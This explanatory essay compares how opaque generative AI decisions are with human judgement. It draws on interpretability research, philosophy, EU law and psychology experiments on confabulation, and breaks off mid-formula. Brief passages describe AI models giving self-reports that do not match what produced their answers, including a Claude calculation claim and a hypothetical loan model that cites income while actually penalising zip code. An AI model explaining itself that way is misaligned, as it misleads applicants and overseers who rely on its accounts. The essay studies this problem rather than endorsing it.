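# How opaque AI decisions are compared with human judgement

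## What opacity means, and how a generative model produces an answer

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from examples to produce text, images or other content. The most familiar kind, the language model, produces text such as essays, computer code, medical information and advice on whether to take a job. There is usually no dependable record of why the model gave a particular answer. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity. A decision is opaque to someone who has no usable account of how it was made.

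Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's standard definition of opacity, which makes it relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to you now if you do not now know everything about it that bears on the result. A woman whose credit card application fails may not know why, while someone at the bank could quickly find out. Similarly, a system that is opaque to everyone today may not be next year.

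A common reply to complaints about opaque models is that people are opaque too. As Fortune (2025) reports it, we depend on other people all day without seeing what they think, and psychologists have shown that people sometimes misunderstand their own thinking. The strength of this reply depends a lot on how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### One answer, step by step

Our example is the unfinished sentence "the opposite of small is". The model dimensions we use are those of gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download, as given in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

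Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 entries. The model stores a list of 2,880 numbers for each entry and looks up the list for each token in the text. These stored numbers are among the model's 116.8 billion weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers.

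The lists then pass through 36 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so that the numbers at "is" can include information from "opposite" and "small". A second block then transforms the numbers at each position separately. In gpt-oss this block holds 128 alternative sub-networks, and a small routing step picks four of them for each token, so each token uses only about 5.1 billion weights. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. Unlike weights, they depend on the input. The layers do only arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the code contains no instructions about opposites.

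After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user or operator chooses. Suppose, with made-up scores, that the vocabulary held only three words, and "large" scored 5, "big" 4 and "tall" 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. Halve the temperature and "large" rises to 88 per cent.

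The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation to produce the next one, until it draws a marker that ends the answer. Because each token becomes input for the next step, a single different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer, though how much answers vary in practice has to be measured.

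Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. The same loop produces this text, called the chain of thought, token by token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example, adapted from real responses, in which models answer a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model wrote several paragraphs in which it tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then answered "coffee bean". The written steps help because later tokens can build on them, but they may or may not record how the model reached its answer. In the riddle, the reasoning model rated the pencil and the candle as good fits, then picked the coffee bean in the next sentence.

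### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights hold random numbers and the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run huge amounts of text through the model, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the scores above, the error is about 0.33 if the text continues with "large" and about 4.3 if it continues with "tall". An algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over the rest of the text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens.

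Post-training adjusts the same weights further. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward solutions that pass a program's checks, as in mathematics and coding.

Developers wrote the training procedure, but nobody wrote the decision rule. Whatever makes the model continue with "large" took shape in the weights during training, along with everything else the model can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

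People do make many decisions around the model, though, and one can ask about those in the ordinary way. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) give an example from American hospitals, where a model selected patients for a health programme. Its designers had treated high medical costs as a sign of high medical need. Hospitals spend less on Black patients, so the model recommended healthier white patients over Black patients with greater need. The choice of target explains that pattern without anyone examining the model's internal workings, but it would not explain why a particular patient received her score.

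### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three reasons why people lack an explanation for an algorithm's decision: the algorithm is secret, they lack the technical skill to understand it, or its scale and form prevent even experts with full access from understanding it.

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to recognise. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, describes the sentencing of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man who pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge cited a risk score from a program called COMPAS when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had reached the score, because the company that made it treated the method as a trade secret. A court could have ordered the company to disclose it. Foryciarz and colleagues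 write that many systems notorious for bias used simple statistical techniques that an outsider could have followed if the owners had allowed access. Calling such a system a black box obscures its owner's choice to keep it secret.

When a system is opaque because people lack the skill to understand it, an expert can help. A programmer with enough time may understand a complicated tax program that baffles the taxpayer, and courts already call expert witnesses to explain technical matters like this.

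Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the one that makes generative models peculiar, and gpt-oss illustrates it well because the model is mostly not secret. The main exception is the training text, which OpenAI describes only in outline, as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Anyone with the skill can inspect every weight, but at one second each this would take about 3,700 years, and more than 160 for just the weights used to process a single token. The weights are also unlabelled. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses Humphreys's later term "representational opacity" for this problem. What the network represents is spread over many numbers at once, and often nobody knows a method for working out what they stand for.

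Commercial products combine several sources of opacity. Companies offer many leading models only through a website or a programming interface, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most of the advanced ones. An outsider who cannot explain such a model's answer may also be unable to tell which kind of opacity is responsible.

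Writers disagree about whether the last kind is permanent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls language models opaque both in practice and in principle. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could understand what goes on inside neural networks, and he thinks that view is giving way. His colleague Chris Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that researchers can see every connection and weight, so in principle they have all they need to reason through a network. He is right that the information is complete, but a network is still opaque if a person can't turn that information into a usable account of it.

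### Explaining a decision and predicting it

Explaining a decision means saying what produced it, while predicting it means saying beforehand what it will be. Someone can do either without the other, though people often treat understanding a system and knowing what it will do next as the same thing.

The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on neuroscience and machine learning, gives an example of prediction without explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, but it can also cause headaches and involuntary movements. A program might use these side effects to predict quite well which patients will improve, even though the side effects don't cause the improvement.

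People can sometimes explain a decision they didn't predict. In 2016 Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Chesterman recounts that in the first game the program made a move that Lee said no human would have played. It became clear only later that the move had prepared the win. People could then explain what the move did for the game, but the programmers still couldn't say how the program had come up with its strategies. Sampling is a simpler example. If the three-word model above outputs "big", we can explain the result fully, since "big" had a 27 per cent chance and the random draw selected it. But with the same knowledge beforehand, we would have predicted "large".

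Prediction and explanation do overlap in one respect. If the Parkinson's patients take a painkiller, their headaches go away but their Parkinson's drug still helps them, so a forecast based on headaches fails while one based on dopamine still works. The Transmitter describes a current view in statistics and machine learning that a causal explanation is simply a prediction that keeps working when somebody intervenes, that is, deliberately changes an input or a part to see what happens. Someone who has only seen a model's past answers may predict similar answers very well but have no idea what the model will do when circumstances change.

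The easiest way to get an explanation of a decision is to ask whoever or whatever made it. A self-report is a person's or model's account of how it decided or would decide. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the answer. An explanation that sounds sincere but doesn't rest on the real cause is a confabulation. Fortune quotes Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, on a case in which a Claude model's self-report described doing a calculation, but the team's tools for looking inside the network found "no evidence at all" of one. This is a reason to doubt the report, but not quite proof that it was false, because the tools can miss things.

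A report can be faithful without drawing on special knowledge. If you correctly say that you chose a flat for its size, a friend who had seen your last fifty choices might have said the same. You have privileged access only if you know something about your decision process that an outsider with the same record of your behaviour doesn't. A test of self-knowledge therefore needs to compare your reports with such an outsider's guesses.

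### What an observer can record

The evidence available for checking a model's self-report is very different from the evidence available for checking a person's. The table applies to an observer who has the model's weights.

| | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Inner activity | Every activation, for as many inputs as one likes | A few neurons, or coarse averages over many |
| Wiring | Every connection and its strength | Partial maps, mostly without the strengths |
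| Same decision again | Yes, with prompt, weights and random draws held fixed | No; the person remembers, and the brain has changed |
| Altering a part | Any weight or activation, leaving the rest alone | Rarely, and with little precision |
| Common ground with the observer | Human language, learned from text | Body, language and upbringing |

Most of the entries on recording and altering follow Olah's essay on why his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. He adds that researchers anywhere can study exactly the same network and build on each other's findings, whereas human subjects leave when a study ends.

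Repeating a run takes more care than the table suggests. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. A busy server may change the order depending on what else it is processing. DeepSeek rewrote its low-level code so that the output for a token is identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch. Customers using someone else's server generally can't control this.

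Researchers can make precise changes to part of a model's computation while it is producing an answer, which nobody can do to a person in mid-sentence. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an Anthropic experiment with the prompt "the opposite of small is". The researchers found activations that represented the idea of an antonym and replaced them with those for a synonym. The model then produced "little" instead of "large".

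We can often make sense of other people's behaviour because they are like us. If a nurse snaps at a question at the end of a twelve-hour shift, we can guess why without a brain scan, because we have been tired ourselves. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists experience, motivation and value among the points where human judgement and a language model's output differ. Observers can't use their own case as a guide on these points, since a model may write like a tired nurse without ever having worked a shift.

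Instruments can measure far more of the model than of the brain, but full access to the model has not brought full understanding. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that neuroscientists learned a similar lesson from brains, where watching individual neurons respond to an input often fails to reveal how the system computes. Intervening on neurons also has limits. The Transmitter reports that fully understanding a network's circuits could, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible combination of just 100 neurons would take about 10³⁰ experiments. Real networks may be easier to study than the worst case. Olah gives the example of an image-recognition network whose early stages contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for researchers to study every one.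 But in gpt-oss, the running list of 2,880 numbers, recorded after each of 36 layers, alone amounts to more than 100,000 activations for a single token.

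## Arguments over whether people and AI systems are opaque in the same way

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes a careful philosophical case that people are opaque too. It argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Several philosophers have since replied to it.

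The original paper and most of the replies were written with classifiers in mind. A classifier sorts a case into a category or gives it a score, such as a risk of reoffending, without giving reasons. A language model will give reasons in fluent sentences if asked, which changes some of the arguments substantially.

### The double-standard argument

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument but gives a clear reconstruction of it, which runs roughly as follows:

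1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than human decision-makers.
2. If they are no less transparent, it is a mistake to insist that they become more so.
3. So it is a mistake to insist on it.

The case for the first premise starts from ordinary human decisions. A loan officer may like an applicant within seconds, partly because of the applicant's clothes, and later explain the loan by pointing to the applicant's income. People can be sincerely wrong about why they chose something. Yet we accept a few sentences about the factor that seemed to matter most, and don't ask for a record of what happened in the officer's brain.

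Zerilli and colleagues argue that, since we justify human actions from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, we should justify algorithmic decisions in a similar way. To take this stance is to explain and predict what something does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as when we say that a chess computer moved its queen because it "wanted" to protect the piece. Dennett contrasts it with the design stance, which explains how a thing works from the way it is built, and the physical stance, which uses physics. If a program rates a driver as likely to have an accident, it may be enough to say that his age, inexperience and many trips at night raised the score.

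They support a legal right to an explanation but disagree with others about its form. They criticise a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which said that regulators must be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and law, even if those systems are less accurate. If a simpler program misses more tumours, requiring it harms patients for the sake of a kind of transparency that no doctor provides.

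The first premise is hard to establish. Experiments in which people give the wrong reasons for their decisions show that human explanations sometimes fail, but the premise requires something like evidence that they fail as often as explanations of a machine's decisions. "Transparent" also has several meanings, since we can record far more of what happens inside a model but can more easily guess a person's motives.

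Language models seem to make the premise easier to satisfy, because they can produce a practical reason for any answer. But if a model or a clever lawyer could have defended the opposite answer equally well, the defence is weak evidence of what produced the answer.

Young (2022) attributes the double standard to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. Even if this belief is why people demand more of machines, there may be good reasons to do so.

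### When the design matters more than the reasons

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that there may be a double standard and defend it, as Ross notes in *AI and the expert* (2022). They describe two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

The Boeing 737 Max illustrates one of them. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent a false reading of the plane's angle, and an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That is accurate, but it is not much use to an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash. She needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. The argument generalises from cases like this:

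1. People should make consequential decisions as transparent as they can at a reasonable cost.
2. We can often explain how an algorithm's design led to its output, but we can rarely explain how a brain's wiring led to a belief or an intention.
3. So, by default, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

People also choose how to build an algorithm, so they are more responsible for what it does than for what another adult does. The higher standard for algorithms is only a default, and it might not be justified if it would keep a very useful opaque system out of a hospital.

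We sometimes explain human behaviour from the design stance too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder, and it would be misleading to say that they wanted to insult anyone. But neuroscience can seldom explain an ordinary decision in this way.

The second premise is only partly true for language models. Engineers wrote the rules the plane's system followed, so they could find and change the bad one. No engineer wrote a rule for a particular answer from gpt-oss, and the model's number of layers explains almost nothing about that answer. The premise does hold for the choices developers make around the model, such as using medical costs as a sign of need in the American hospital programme.

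The other situation arises when a system is working properly but nobody can say in ordinary terms what it responds to. Suppose an image classifier takes in 1,200 pixel values, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀, and one of the quantities it computes from them is

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

If this quantity largely determines whether the classifier reports a dog, we may have no grounds for saying that it "believes" dogs have four legs. On Dennett's account, we can attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The classifier may have no belief that meets this condition, so the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues prefer may not exist for it.

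A language model that can process images may have the same problem, even though it can write in ordinary words that it saw a dog's four legs. The arithmetic behind that sentence may be as strange as the formula above. We can at least test the explanation by covering the legs. If the model still answers "dog", the legs were probably not necessary for the answer, though they may have contributed to it.

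### Reasons that people have to live up to

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because she dislikes his accent, but says he lacked experience. Later, another applicant arrives with no experience and an accent she likes. If she hires him, her colleagues may call her inconsistent. She knows this, so she has a motive to apply the standard she stated.

Some philosophers call this mindshaping. On their view, when people say what they believe or why they acted, they are often committing themselves as well as describing what is in their minds. This suggests another reply to the double-standard argument:

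1. Someone who gives a reason for a decision usually takes on a commitment to decide by that reason in future, and other people criticise her if she doesn't.
2. Under this pressure, the stated reason tends to become a real cause of her later decisions, even if it wasn't the cause of the original one.
3. A program that explains a classifier's decisions has no such effect on the classifier.
4. So people's stated reasons are sometimes a better guide to their decisions than a program's explanations are to a classifier's.

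The third premise is true of the usual explanation programs. One of them, LIME, explains a single decision without changing the classifier. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows roughly which features matter for similar cases.

This matters when two features are correlated. Suppose a classifier predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and younger offenders in the records are more likely to belong to one ethnic group. An explanation program might wrongly report that the classifier relied on age, and the report would stay false until a programmer noticed and corrected it. By contrast, a judge who wrongly said she had relied on age might rely on it next time.

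If a judge sticks to her stated reasons in later cases, the next defendant may benefit. But her consistency doesn't help a defendant who wants to know why he got three years, because it doesn't make her account of his sentence true.

It is also unclear how strong the social pressure to act on stated reasons is. One argument for strong pressure is that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, so most people must live up to them. But such complaints may be rare because few people can compare enough of a recruiter's decisions to notice that her reasons keep changing. A rejected applicant usually sees only his own rejection. The pressure should be stronger where colleagues or higher courts regularly read the decisions.

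Language models weaken the third premise because the same network produces both the decision and the stated reason. If a model writes that it rejected a candidate for lack of experience, that sentence becomes part of its input when it assesses the next candidate in the same conversation. The sentence can then affect the next decision, much as the recruiter's announcement affected hers.

If a company uses a model to assess 10,000 applications, each in a separate conversation, a reason the model gives in one has no influence on the others unless software copies it across. Even within one conversation, a stated reason may not influence what the model does later, and at least one model has broken a principle it had stated.

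Updates are a further difficulty. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes its title from Hatherley's term for cases in which a seemingly unchanged AI system gives different outputs for the same input at different times, and the user can't understand why. We may learn little about a chatbot in May from a reason that a chatbot with the same name gave in March. Judges also change their minds, but lawyers can quote a judge's earlier rulings to her and expect an answer.

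### Whether an official can rely on a black box

A different objection concerns the person who uses the system. Imagine a member of a parole board who knows that a risk program has a good record. She looks at a prisoner's score and follows it. Even if the score is accurate, the prisoner might complain that nobody considered his case:

1. Anyone who decides about another person's liberty or livelihood owes that person due consideration, which involves weighing the relevant facts of the case.
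2. An official who simply adopts the output of a black box doesn't know which facts counted towards it, or how much.
3. So she has not given the person due consideration, whether or not the decision was correct.

Pointing out that people are opaque too does not rebut this argument. An official who decides on a hunch may also fail to weigh the facts, and if she does, the prisoner has the same complaint against her. Under this argument, the same standard applies to both kinds of decision, and relying on a black box falls short of it.

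A better answer is that we regularly rely on reasoning we don't understand. Ross thinks philosophers have compared AI with ordinary reasoners when they should compare it with experts. Families leave their homes because of hurricane forecasts they can't check, and patients would need something like medical training to follow a specialist's reasoning fully. We usually think it reasonable and ethical for them to defer. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as evidence that a process is trustworthy, so we could use an opaque system if we had other good evidence that it was trustworthy. On this view, the board member might treat a risk score as she would a psychiatrist's report.

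The comparison between human experts and AI systems works less well for parole than for hurricanes. If a prisoner objects to a psychiatrist's report, another psychiatrist can examine the reasoning, whereas a large neural network may be opaque to every expert. Parole decisions also pass judgement on a person, which hurricane forecasts don't. A family in a hurricane's path wants to know where the storm is going, and a reliable method can tell them. A prisoner wants an accurate decision too, but he also wants the parole board to hear his case. A psychiatrist's report can inform the board without replacing its judgement, and a risk score would have to be used in the same way.

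A language model can provide something closer to such a report. Suppose it writes a memo recommending release because the prisoner has completed a training course and has somewhere to live. The board member can check both claims against the file and decide how much they matter. If she does this, she has considered those facts, whether or not they influenced the model. She also needs to check what the memo leaves out. A well-written memo may tempt her to sign without doing any of this, and then the prisoner's complaint is as strong as before.

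### What the opacity might hide

Hill is willing to suppose that AI systems and people are equally transparent. He objects to the second premise of the double-standard argument, on the grounds that the same amount of opacity can hide very different things:

1. Whether we should accept opacity in a decision-maker depends on how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are.
2. The hidden processes in people evolved slowly and are similar from one person to another, while those in AI systems change fast and vary with the data and the goals.
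3. So AI systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

Hill's extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that an AI might carry out its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. Human officials make bad decisions for reasons they can't explain, but Hill is confident that none of them would choose such an outcome.

Hill's more practical example is prejudice. Zerilli and colleagues had answered worries about biased algorithms by pointing out that people are biased too. They suggested that compulsory software updates could do for machines what continuing education does for professionals. Hill thinks this is a good answer if machines only repeat human racism, but he worries that they will develop new forms of it and new ways to hide it. Ross describes how this could happen. Even if developers delete race from the data,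 the system might combine a person's zip code and university in a way that amounts to a judgement based on race. People have learned to look for employers who dislike a particular group, but few would think to check that combination.

Hill denies that this is a double standard. If new kinds of humans appeared whose minds were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, he would not want them to make our decisions either.

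This is largely an argument about prediction. We accept hunches we can't explain because we know roughly what people with hunches do. Hill may be too generous to people, since human prejudices have varied a lot between countries and centuries, and people have started catastrophic wars. He may also underrate how uniform AI can be. A bank with 1,000 loan officers has 1,000 sets of hunches, but if it replaces them with one model, the same weights apply to every applicant. Decisions become more alike, but one undetected prejudice can affect every applicant.

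Some prejudices are easier to detect in a model than in a person. A tester can send a model the same loan application thousands of times, changing only the name, but a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. Hill could reply that this method finds only the prejudices somebody has thought to test for, and that he is worried about the others.

The argument seems stronger for language models than for classifiers. If a classifier penalises an applicant's zip code, he gets a refusal with no explanation, which at least gives him a reason to ask questions. A language model that penalises the zip code can also write a plausible explanation that cites his income instead.

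### Understanding less, and predicting more

Zerilli and colleagues compared people with the systems of 2019, and the comparison could change. In June 2026 Horvitz, who is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and West argued that AI systems are coming to know people better while people understand the systems less. According to TechRadar's report on their paper, an AI agent that stays active for long periods and takes part in someone's daily life can build a detailed model of that person, which may cover fears and the need to belong as well as preferences. They also worry about whole ecosystems of AI systems, and want researchers to encourage forms of communication that humans can still follow.

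If they are right, the claim that people and machines are equally opaque to each other will become less true over time. But the trend is uncertain. Amodei thinks that neural networks are becoming easier to understand from the inside. Both could happen at once, because the tools for studying each network could improve while the number of networks grows beyond what anyone can examine.

It is also unclear how well an agent that models someone in this way understands them. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) considers language models that researchers use to account for human choices. Wang argues that the usual evidence supports the claims that these models can predict what a person will choose and write a plausible rationale for the choice, but not the claim that they can explain the choice by identifying what produced it.

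Suppose a woman turns down a bet on a coin toss that would win her £110 or lose her £100. A language model predicts this correctly and writes that losses bother her more than gains please her. That may be her reason, but she would also have refused if she disliked uncertainty or followed a simple rule against gambling. A program that only predicted her refusal, combined with another that wrote a persuasive explanation for it, would match the language model's performance in this case.

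To show that a model has explained a person's choice, Wang would first ask what the explanation is supposed to identify, such as a preference, a rule or a pattern of attention. Researchers then need evidence that distinguishes this explanation from the alternatives. If the explanation is an aversion to losses, they might describe the same outcomes as gains and see whether the person's choice changes as the explanation implies. Finally, they should limit the claim to the tasks and people they have tested. Wang doesn't rule out that language models could meet this standard.

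Wang is writing about models' accounts of human decisions, but the distinction also raises a problem for the double-standard argument. An intentional explanation is useful because it helps us predict what a system will do, but it can do that while naming the wrong cause. In the reoffending example, "age" predicts the classifier's scores quite well as long as age and ethnicity are correlated. It fails for a young man from a group that the classifier favours, and it would badly mislead a court looking for racial discrimination.

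### What the law asks for

Judges mostly have to give practical reasons for their decisions. A losing party needs these reasons to appeal, and a higher court needs them to review the decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons. The reasons have to justify the decision in law. Judges are not expected to report what went on in their brains, and English juries give no reasons for convicting or acquitting. Legal practice supports Zerilli and colleagues on this point.

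The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where a person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. The words "to obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Article 15, which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

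In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be.

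Zerilli and colleagues could welcome most of this, since the court wanted something an ordinary person could use. The word "actually" adds a stricter requirement, that the explanation describe the procedure applied to the customer. If a lender asked a language model to explain a refusal and forwarded the answer, the customer would have a readable account, but the lender might have no evidence that it met this requirement. A better way to check would be to test whether the result changes when her data change.

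Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out, since it can apply even when a human takes the final decision. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. People who are significantly affected by the decision and believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to explain the network's weights.

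Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so it is arguable whether people can use it before the postponed duties begin.

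## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

How opaque people are depends partly on how often they are wrong about their own reasons. Psychologists have studied this for decades, with results that seem to conflict. In some experiments people confidently gave reasons that could not have been right, while in others they described their choices with surprising accuracy.

### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

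*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against self-knowledge. In one of its experiments, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when they explained their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

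The stocking experiment showed that people can miss a cause of their own choice. Nisbett and Wilson used other experiments to find out where people's stated reasons come from. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, in this case "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. People who had only read a description of the experiment guessed which word pairs would have an effect. Their guesses resembled the students' own reports, but neither group was right about which pairs worked.

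Nisbett and Bellows tested this more precisely. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant's intelligence, sympathy and flexibility and how much they liked her, then said how each factor had affected each rating. The researchers could work out the actual average effect of each factor by comparing readers who had been given different versions.

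A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported effects rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 for intelligence, but only 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for liking. Observers who never saw the file, and were asked how such facts would influence them, gave nearly the same answers as the readers, with correlations between the two groups ranging from 0.77 to 0.99.

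Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers, much like the observers, had judged what would plausibly cause such a rating. Everyone knows that good credentials make a person seem intelligent, so both groups were right about that effect. Nisbett and Wilson proposed crediting people with awareness of their own thinking only if their reports are more accurate than those of outsiders who know the general situation. This test is close to the one for privileged access, except that its outsiders hadn't seen the person's behaviour.

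The evidence has some weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have suspected that position mattered but felt silly saying so. And a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. If learning the word pairs raised the share of such answers from 10 to 20 per cent, about half the students who gave them would have done so anyway. The experiment shows that the students as a group overlooked an influence, but not which students it affected. Critics have reanalysed the job-applicant data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

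*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection too, arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Suppose a shopper compares the stockings and decides that the last pair is the sheerest. She might describe this comparison correctly without knowing that the pair's position made it look better. The objection defends her ability to introspect, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why she chose that pair. Her account would lead us to expect the same choice if the shop moved the pair to the left, and we would probably be wrong.

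### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving a wrong reason for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

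People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the count included swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to spot. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found the ones that did as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Some of these explanations referred to features that only the wrong face had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. But a few people praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they still had some memory of their original reason.

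Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness". They raise the possibility that people also make up many of their explanations for choices nobody has tampered with, since the two kinds of explanation look so alike. This doesn't follow from the similarity alone, because a true account of why you liked one face and an invented account of why you liked another may both mention hair or eyes.

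How often people notice a swap varies a lot between experiments. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected about 41 per cent of the changes made to their ratings of how sympathetic someone was. For identification decisions, *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports a detection rate of 19 per cent at the time and 61 per cent once later detections are counted.

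Some participants may also notice the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements and behaviour to argue that many participants do detect it. A participant who thinks the experimenter has made a mistake might politely defend the face in her hand, and her answer would then tell us little about self-knowledge. Others may have had only a weak preference, which would make the wrong face easy to accept. *People confabulate with high confidence* also links confabulation to weakly supported decisions. If this is right, we should be more suspicious of someone's reasons for preferring one of two similar faces than of their reasons for refusing to move to another city.

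Dramatic examples of confabulation come from people with split brains. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* explains that surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the large bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed one such patient a chicken claw in the part of his vision that reaches the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, and a snowy scene in the part that reaches the right. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel. *Creative brains* recounts that when someone asked about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken coop. The speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow, so his case shows that people can produce a reason without access to the cause. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains do the same.

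### Comparing what people say with what they choose

The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies with 1,144 participants in total, the researchers worked out from each person's choices how much each property of the options mattered to them, then tested whether the person could report it.

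In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table. The researchers asked them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it later. A third study used real films, with attributes such as the quality of the plot and dialogue. Participants in that study had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

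The standard model of such a choice gives each option a value:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

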